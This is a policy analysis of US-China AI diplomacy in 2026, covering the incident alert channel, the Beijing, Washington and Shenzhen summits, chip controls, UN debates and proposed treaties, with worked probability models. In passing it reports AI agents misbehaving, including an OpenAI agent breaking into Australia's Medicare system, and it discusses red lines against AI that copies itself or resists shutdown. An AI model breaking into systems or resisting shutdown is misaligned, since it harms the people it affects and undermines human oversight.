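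Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, the first visit by a US president in nine years, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). He had accepted the invitation in 2025, well before anyone outside Anthropic knew of Mythos. He and Xi discussed AI regulation and agreed that their governments would start talks, but they signed nothing on AI. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of specialists' comments, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

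Even this was partly a return to earlier practice. Without any AI disaster beforehand, American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi had both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Two reports from July show how far plans for US-China AI talks had advanced before the Hugging Face incident became known. On 11 July, ten days before OpenAI's admission, Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quoted former officials on what Washington would gain from the talks. They expected Washington to learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, which was a reason to talk even without an accident. On the day of the admission, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed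 a Reuters report that the two governments planned to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September. Trump and Xi had settled on that visit in May, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), so it wasn't a response to the incidents either.

### The Washington summit

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made the proposal in Manhattan, that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

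Four days later, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into Medicare. The same day, a New York Times reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether it had agreed to an emergency line for AI incidents. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, referred the question to other departments, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reproduces a post from that day in which Trump wrote of AI that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and added that China felt the same.

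Xi's position in the talks that day differed slightly from the one Trump attributed to him. *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue, jointly prevent people from misusing AI, and keep the technology under human control. He also said the two countries should not be on guard against each other. The account also reports that Trump agreed that AI matters for humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

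By 26 September the US and Chinese governments had confirmed that they would hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for "super intelligence"), and China promised one for "AI incidents". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). His administration uses SI for AI in general, so an American statement about SI is not necessarily about systems far more capable than people.

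Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) pointed out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. The two governments said only, in a sentence each, that they would set up a channel.

### Whether the channel is working

The memorandum of 20 June 1963 that set up the American–Soviet hotline was much more detailed. Its annex specified the teleprinters, the cable route and a backup radio link. The line opened ten weeks later, on 30 August.

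Bessent gave the fullest public description of the AI channel on 10 November, when he called it a direct way for the two governments to alert each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. There is no public sign that either government has used it since.

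In an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, the commentator Wang Zhiyuan attributed the delay to a dispute. Bessent led the American side of the channel, but at the end of September it was unclear who would answer on the Chinese side. The two governments also had to settle who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security. If each sets its own threshold, one could stay silent about something the other considers an emergency. But if Washington sets it for both, Beijing will see the arrangement as unequal.

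A government may not answer a crisis line. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. According to ABC News, the two governments also promised at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. This suggests that both knew the existing arrangements were weak.

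If officials do answer, the channel's speed could make it more useful than ordinary diplomacy. An early warning is better evidence of an accident than a denial after the event, because an attacker would rarely warn the victim in advance. Suppose Beijing thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely, and believes Washington would send an early warning in 60% of accidents and 5% of attacks. An early warning should then raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of an accident from 50% to about 92%, or 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05).

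This requires the developer to notice before the victim does and tell its government at once. Developers often noticed first in 2026, but OpenAI took weeks to find the Medicare breach and almost another month to report it. A bilateral channel wouldn't have covered that breach, because the victim was Australia. It also may not have helped with the Chinese ship that American forces nearly boarded, because nobody realised until the last moment that a chatbot had made a mistake.

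### Two approaches at the United Nations

While Bessent was negotiating an alert line with China, American diplomats at the UN Security Council were rejecting international controls on AI. The two positions are compatible because an alert line does not limit what either country builds. The United States also needed only one other government to agree to it.

China prefers a larger forum, the UN. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that Guo was asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue was enough for governing AI worldwide. He said that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington. China could gain allies at the UN. At a conference in Shanghai in July, it had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times.

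The UN General Assembly had already created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments in August 2025, but neither can make binding rules, and both exclude military uses. The speeches of September 2026, including those that called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, did not change these limits. The two countries that matter most for restraint could not agree on where to negotiate it or on its terms.

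### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the two sides expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been a start on shared standards. He also warned that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

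Headlines that day reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) traces the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump said it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails, then added that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

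Yang and Wang's official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), does not use the phrase. They report that Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. This was one sentence at the end of a paragraph about Taiwan, trade, drugs, illegal migrants and telephone fraud. In their account, Trump listed superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan, but according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the plan is for the relationship as a whole.

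We can say only that Trump said he favoured some minimum guardrail and believed Xi did too. Neither side has described that guardrail, so it can't constrain anyone.

Bessent's claim about military AI is more specific, but China has not publicly confirmed it either. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC on 20 November that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that both sides agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Yang and Wang do not mention military AI. In 2024, by contrast, both governments included the commitment on nuclear weapons in their own published accounts. The new principle would cover far more operations than that commitment.

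The principle would also have made no difference to the military failures of 2026. People were involved at every stage when American forces prepared to board the Chinese ship, and a person stopped them. A person also made the final decision in the strike on Minab, if Anthropic's chief executive is right. To address those cases, a rule would have to specify how long someone must spend checking a target, or how old the intelligence may be, because "a human being involved" could otherwise mean an officer who approves a target every few seconds.

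The White House had said in September that the next exchange in the AI dialogue would happen by November. Neither Yang and Wang nor AsiaOne describes a separate meeting of AI experts in Shenzhen, so the leaders' conversation may have been that exchange.

### Chip controls in the same week

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. The new measures covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power from chips they can't buy. Nvidia's H200 remained the most capable chip that China could buy with a licence. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind.

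Export controls on chips restrict China's AI developers without requiring China's consent. A treaty would limit both countries, but the controls limit only China and protect the American lead. The United States could later trade them for Chinese restraint, but nobody offered such a trade in 2026. American negotiators had kept the subject out of the September talks, and the two governments agreed on AI incidents partly because they did not address the competition over chips.

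The United States began restricting advanced chip sales to China in 2022, so the November controls should not be treated as a reaction to the summer's incidents. They also came during a spying controversy around Nvidia's chief executive, in which China called the accusations groundless. The incidents are more clearly connected to Bessent's argument after Shenzhen that attackers' use of Chinese models was a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead.

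### Britain's proposal

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

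Britain now wants international principles to come before a dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is a notable change for Britain. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, China signed the joint statement, but Britain and the United States refused.

The G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, and works by consensus. A sentence about human control might pass, since Xi keeps using similar words and Bessent has endorsed them for military decisions. A commitment to disclose incidents would be harder to agree on, because it would oblige governments to get embarrassing facts from their own companies and publish them. If Trump still opposes global rules in 2027, the easiest way to get American agreement will be to drop that commitment.

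### Where the year's results stand on the ladder

| Date in 2026 | Result | Strongest form of agreement it can count as |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May | The US and China agree to hold talks on AI | None yet |
| September | Security Council debate on AI | None between the US and China |
| 26 September | The US and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Contact channel, with no published operating rules |
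| 10 November | Bessent expects the two sides to exchange testing practices | Shared standards, if they do it |
| 19 November | Trump reports support for "minimum guardrails" | None until somebody defines them |
| 20 November | Bessent reports agreement on humans in military decisions | Joint statement, if China confirms it |
| 30 November | Burnham proposes the Manchester Compact | Joint statement or shared standards, if the G20 adopts it |

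Nothing in 2026 came near binding limits with verification. The channel is the only result that both rivals announced in matching words.

### What caused the channel

The incidents plausibly shaped the September agreement. In May the two governments agreed to talk about AI in general, and the July reports still described talks about risks and rivalry. In September, after several incidents over the summer, they reached an agreement specifically about incidents.

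Wang argues that the near miss with the Chinese ship was the direct cause. CNN revealed it on 18 September, the negotiators met for eight hours on 20 September, and the two governments published the result on 26 September. But Wang concedes that neither government has connected the two, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the case. The two days between CNN's report and the meeting also left little time to prepare a proposal. American officials had known about the ship since the spring, so it could have influenced them well before the public heard of it. If so, the near miss influenced a few officials without the public alarm through which most people expect warning shots to work.

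The Australian breach is much less likely to have prompted Bessent's proposal. He made it four days before the Australian public learned of the breach and only a day after the prime minister's office did, so the breach could have led to the proposal only if Washington had heard about it privately. The breach may still have made both governments more willing to confirm the channel that weekend.

The jump in hacking ability fits the timing better, because Anthropic restricted Mythos a month before the Beijing summit. It would also explain why officials wanted a way to tell a malfunction from an attack, since an agent that can break into well-defended systems makes a mistaken accusation more likely, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. But Trump and Xi might have discussed AI in May without Mythos, as Biden and Xi did in 2024, and there is little evidence that Mythos influenced them beyond the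 order of events.

A related explanation is that China feared American agencies might use a model like Mythos against it. Anthropic chose who got Mythos and had stopped serving Chinese-owned companies the year before, so Chinese defenders couldn't expect to use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. That fear would be a good reason to accept a channel, but an equally good reason to build a Chinese equivalent.

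There is little direct evidence for this fear. Bessent proposed the channel, and China took several days to confirm it. In July, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said instead that the Trump administration wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They had some grounds for confidence. Wang cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 39 points on a chat leaderboard. That means people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−39/400))). However, chat performance is a poor guide to hacking ability, and a frightened government would be unlikely to admit its fear.

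The trade truce best explains the setting for the AI channel. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade negotiations, as the title of Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) indicates. China's foreign ministry announced the channel as one of eight results, alongside others on trade, drugs and pandas. Trump and Xi extended the truce by two months at the same summit. Both wanted to show that the relationship was producing results, and a channel required them to give up almost nothing. On 8 September three American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs, a practice called distillation. Beijing might have cancelled the talks over this if relations had been worse.

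But a truce doesn't explain why the two governments chose to discuss AI, or AI incidents in particular. The most plausible explanation is that better relations made some agreement likely, concern about AI's growing abilities had probably put it on the agenda by May, and the summer's incidents then helped turn a general dialogue into a channel with a definite purpose. Chinese fear may also have contributed, but there is less evidence for it than for the other causes.

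How much the incidents contributed depends on how likely an agreement was without them. If governments had a 60% chance of agreeing on a channel anyway, and the incidents raised this to 80% without ever making agreement less likely, then a quarter of the cases in which a channel appeared, or (80 − 60)/80, would not have existed without them. If the original chance was only 20%, the share would be three-quarters. The 60% assumption is hard to dismiss because the July reports show that officials were already planning to discuss AI risks, though they don't show that anyone was planning an incident line.

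### What each view can claim

People who doubt that a clear warning will come in time can point out that none came in 2026. The main governments never all agreed that an incident was evidence of a danger from AI itself, and Trump was as opposed to global rules in November as in September. But governments did agree to the channel, which shows that they can agree on something without a clear warning.

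Two rivals agreed on an incident channel 67 days after OpenAI's first admission, which is some evidence that incidents can prompt agreement. The months that followed gave less reason to expect later incidents to push governments further. More companies disclosed cases of misbehaving agents in September and October, and attacks by people using AI increased through the autumn, but in Shenzhen the leaders added only general principles, one of them undefined and another unconfirmed by China. By the end of November, there was no sign that repeated incidents were gradually weakening American opposition to limits.

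Bessent's remarks are the best evidence for the view that governments would respond to AI incidents with blame and racing, because he openly used Chinese misuse of AI to argue for an American lead. But Beijing kept talking to Washington even though Washington accused Chinese companies of copying American models, tightened its chip controls and rejected global rules. Blame and racing did not prevent a contact channel, although they may well have kept the two governments from attempting anything stronger.

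## Whether to bargain before a warning or wait for one

The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 doesn't restrict what either country builds. If they also want binding limits on AI, they can start bargaining now or wait for a clear warning. Bargaining now means asking for sacrifices while many officials still think the danger is remote. But nobody knows yet which country will end up ahead, and people are more willing to share a prize before they know who has won it.

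Suppose the winner of the race would gain 10 and the loser nothing, while an agreement to hold back and share the benefits would be worth 6 to each country, because both would avoid the costs of racing. A country that thinks it has an even chance of winning expects 5 from racing, so it should prefer the agreement. If it thinks its chance is above 60%, it should refuse. Overconfidence can therefore prevent an early deal. If each country thinks it has a 70% chance, both will refuse, even though their actual chances can't add up to more than 100%.

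Shortly before the Beijing summit in May 2026, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, put the American lead at eight months, so the race is no longer even. It is unclear whether the lead will last or whether eight months is enough to matter. A government that waits for a warning may also learn the answers to these questions while it waits.

### What waiting might bring

McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China under President Biden, describes the strongest argument for waiting but does not recommend waiting. American and Soviet negotiators made no substantial progress on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis made them feel responsible for preventing a catastrophe. China's leaders have never experienced a similar crisis, so one involving AI might change their priorities more than years of meetings would.

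Alarm doesn't always lead governments to act, though, even when acting would require little sacrifice. Before COVID-19, biosecurity experts had warned about experiments that make viruses deadlier or more contagious. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out that few researchers do this work and argues that society gains almost nothing from it. Governments could have banned the riskiest experiments without first determining where the COVID-19 virus came from. By August 2025 they had done little or nothing to coordinate a ban, and political argument over the subject may have made one harder to achieve.

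*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a mathematical model of the AI race to explain why alarm might not slow it. In the model, one side deploys advanced AI first, and a disaster would hurt both sides equally. A warning that makes the disaster look worse lowers the value of going first and of going second by the same amount, so neither side gains a reason to hold back. The warning can even speed up the race. If a government thinks disaster is 20% likely if it builds the AI itself and 30% likely if its rival does, making the disaster look worse gives it more reason to get there first.

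This result depends on the assumption that somebody will eventually deploy the AI. If both sides can stop, greater fear makes stopping more attractive. But the model suggests a warning would help most if it led governments to change what the winner gets, for example by making the winner pay for damage or share its profits. A likely winner will resist both, which is another reason to negotiate such rules early.

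Waiting also makes limits harder to enforce. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper cites an estimate that, as methods improve, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The treaty would require monitoring of every cluster of more than 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate of improvement, inspectors trying to catch equally capable training would have to monitor clusters of about five chips after one year and about two chips after two years.

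On this trend, the first of those years has passed. The figure of 16 is only MIRI's best guess, so governments may have more room than it suggests. They could also have less, because progress isn't steady. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of computation.

### Getting ahead first

Some people would rather wait for a bigger lead in AI than for a disaster. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could put it behind permanently, so it would be tempted to break the treaty. He thought the United States and its allies could pause for six months at a dangerous moment and stay ahead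 if they had a two-year lead, but not if they had a two-month lead.

McGuire thinks a bigger lead would also help the United States bargain. Tighter chip controls could widen the gap from eight months to 18 or 24. China would then see American AI as a grave threat and might welcome talks that put even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to keep its promises, because it would expect better American AI to detect cheating. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) similarly argues that safety talks with China are most promising when the United States is far ahead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends.

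Widening the American lead also takes time. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the lead would grow by at most a month each month, so going from 8 months to 18 would take at least ten months. If China kept advancing at half the American pace, it would take 20. At METR's recent estimate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would grow about 47-fold in those 20 months.

The leader might also lose interest in a deal, as in the example above, where a country confident of winning refuses to share. The country behind might not give in either. In 1946 the United States had the only atomic bombs, yet the Soviet Union rejected the American plan and built its own bombs. McGuire reports that Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms talks for weakening the Soviet Union. In *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a Townhall columnist recalls mentioning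 American–Soviet nuclear coordination while in Beijing and being told that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". People who believe this seem least likely to sign a deal when their country is furthest behind.

Aschenbrenner's precedent is the nuclear nonproliferation system, in which countries get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they don't build bombs. But the United States and the Soviet Union both sponsored the 1968 treaty behind that system, and it mainly restricts countries that had no bombs. The precedent shows how the United States and China might together restrain other countries, not how they might restrain each other.

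AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* recommends competing with China while talking to it, because the gap between the US and China has narrowed and China will develop advanced AI anyway. McGuire would also accept a narrow dialogue on safety now. The two sides mostly disagree about when to seek limits.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt to agree on binding limits now has a 10% chance of success. A government that waits instead has a 30% chance of seeing a clear warning in time. The chance of a later agreement is 50% if a warning comes and 5% if none does. Waiting then succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.185, or 18.5%.

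A government can try for an agreement now and, if that fails, try again later. Its chance of success is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.185, or about 27%, compared with 10% for a single attempt now and 18.5% for waiting.

| Approach | Chance of agreement |
|---|---|
| Try now and never again | 10% |
| Wait | 18.5% |
| Try now, then again later | 26.7% |
| Try now, then again later, but the first failure halves the later chance | 18.3% |
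| Try now, then again later, and the first attempt raises the chance of agreement after a clear warning to 60% | 29.4% |

Trying now would be a mistake only if a failed attempt cut the chance of a later agreement by about half or more. That could happen if leaders publicly rejected limits and couldn't change their minds without embarrassment, or if people came to see limits as one party's cause. But early failures can also leave something useful behind, as the stalled test-ban talks and the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory guidelines did.

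As with repeated incidents, the same rivalry could defeat both attempts, which would lower the combined chance of agreement below 27%. But it would still be at least 18.5%, the chance from waiting alone, unless the first attempt harmed the second's chances.

### Agreements made in a panic

Frightened leaders may also sign an agreement that is weak or aimed at the wrong problem. After an AI-assisted biological attack, for instance, they might require chatbots to refuse questions about viruses without restricting the training of more powerful models. If an agreement made in a panic does half as much good as one negotiated calmly, the value of waiting falls to 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.035 = 0.11, which is hardly better than the 0.10 from a single attempt now.

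Early agreements can be weak because nobody feels much urgency. The 1985 ozone convention, for example, set no limits on the gases causing the damage. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* suggests that governments should instead accept restrictions on AI at once, because AI develops so much faster than the ozone layer thinned. They would then use the first stage of the agreement to work out how well prepared the world must be before they relax the restrictions. They could also learn during that stage how the restrictions affect safety research.

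This would suit an emergency, because leaders could freeze development without first agreeing on when to end the freeze. But a government that suspects the freeze will become permanent has good reason to refuse it.

### What governments could prepare

Preparation could make a warning more likely to lead to an agreement. But in the worked example a clear warning comes only 30% of the time, so raising the chance of agreement after one by ten percentage points adds only three points to the overall chance of agreement from waiting. Raising the chance of agreement without a warning by ten points adds seven, though that may be harder. Preparations that would help whether or not a warning comes are therefore especially valuable.

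Incident reporting can help people notice an early warning, though no preparation can make a warning come early. Developers hold most of the evidence and have the most to lose by publishing it, so governments would probably have to require reports, as only some places do so far. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

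How officials present incidents also matters. Rachit Dubey and colleagues found in 2025 that people thought climate change was having a bigger effect when a chart showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when it showed gradually rising temperatures. Severity levels like those IST has proposed might help in the same way, because an announcement that an incident has reached the level where the damage may be irreversible is harder to ignore than another small rise in a trend.

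Joint investigation would help with attribution. Rival governments need experts whom both trust, and they should choose them before an incident, when objecting to a name doesn't look like a cover-up. Each government could nominate investigators and strike names off the other's list, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do. Some likely candidates already know one another through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together Chinese and Western scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* calls for a stronger global network of technical experts, with conferences and visiting researchers. But these scientists have no power to enter a laboratory or demand its records.

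MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a modest way to build such relationships between governments. Technical experts from American and Chinese agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce a few specific risks, such as cyberattacks and AI mistakes that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither country would have to make concessions in return for the other's cooperation, and the talks would not cover export controls.

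MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks in Geneva in May 2024 stalled partly because the wrong people attended. The United States sent technical experts, but China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. By the end of November 2026, there was no public sign that technical experts had met under the new dialogue.

A dialogue like this requires so little that it could survive Trump's opposition to global rules. It wouldn't produce limits by itself, and MacCarthy and Schonander don't want it to aim for a treaty or even shared norms. But after an accident, each government would at least know whom to call and how the other tests its models.

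Some people preparing for warning shots want a plan for the first 72 hours after an incident that sets out who will brief officials and what the briefers will propose. They fear that otherwise a developer will describe the problem as a fault in one model and that this description will become the accepted one. Such a plan could help governments see a wider danger, but it would be of little use if no warning came.

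### MIRI's draft treaty

Verification could make restraint easier for rivals, and a draft text would give them something to adopt while attention lasted. MIRI's draft offers both and doesn't depend on a disaster. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that a crisis, a near miss, public pressure or policymakers' better understanding of the danger might prompt governments to act.

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. The draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. The United States and China would run the treaty together, each with a veto.

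Governments would have 120 days to find their large chip clusters and bring them into monitored buildings. By MIRI's figures, 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in less than three hours, while 16 would need two years. The most dangerous clusters are the easiest to find. Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 draw 70 megawatts, and satellites can detect the power lines and waste heat. But 1,000 hidden chips could reach the ceiling in about 12 days, and MIRI estimates that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Governments would also need sales records, whistleblowers and their own spies to find hidden chips.

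Remote methods of checking chips are still at an early stage, so inspectors would need physical access. Governments could practise now, for example by letting a few foreign inspectors test their methods at a data centre without restricting the centre's work. Such a trial would be useful whether or not a warning came.

Politically, little has changed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* appeared in a conference's proceedings in July 2026, and its abstract still says that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. MIRI suggests working toward one in stages, with secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs coming before any limits. The United States and China have agreed on secure channels, at least for incidents.

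### The call for red lines

In September 2025, the less detailed *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on which uses and behaviours of AI to prohibit, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and so has the Chinese AI company Z.ai.

The campaign gives examples of red lines, such as bans on AI systems that can copy themselves without permission or that people can't immediately shut down, but it doesn't endorse particular ones. Leaving the choice open makes its statement easier to sign, but postpones the hardest work. A ban on AI that people can't shut down would have little effect until governments agree on how to test whether a system can be shut down.

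Even if the organisers' own timetable had been met, governments might only just have been starting to negotiate a treaty by the deadline. The organisers hoped that a summit in India in February 2026 would endorse some initial red lines and that a UN meeting in Geneva in July would define a clearer set. By the end of the year, they wanted either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by a group of countries launching them.

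In the first six months the organisers held six workshops in five countries and engaged with diplomats from more than 20. Participants kept naming the same six dangers, among them loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, also called for international red lines on AI in September, according to Stanciuc's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that he wanted independent verification as well.

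But with less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement the signatories asked for. On 24 November, Guterres was still telling the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for the most capable AI and common ways to evaluate its risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

### When somebody else uses the plan

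The people who use a prepared plan in an emergency may not be the people who wrote it. A government with powers to inspect data centres and monitor AI researchers could use those powers against its domestic critics. A register of every large chip cluster would help inspectors, but a rival's armed forces could also use it to choose bombing targets.

MIRI's draft goes further than most because it would allow countries to sabotage or attack facilities if they have credible evidence that those facilities are developing superintelligence. It calls for other measures first except in emergencies, forbids using an attack as a pretext for regime change or seizing territory, and requires the attacker to explain itself publicly. The council that runs the treaty would then review the attack, but it would begin with only the United States and China as members and decide by consensus. It apparently couldn't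 find an American strike unjustified unless the United States agreed.

MIRI accepts that governments could abuse parts of the treaty, but argues that the alternative is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only people who expect someone to build a superintelligence soon.

Publishing drafts early would help legislators and other governments spot powers slipped in after a disaster. An easy exit would also limit the damage if somebody turned the treaty to another purpose. MIRI instead chose a treaty of unlimited duration, and a country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. These rules make it harder for a country to leave in order to race, but also harder to leave a treaty that is being misused.
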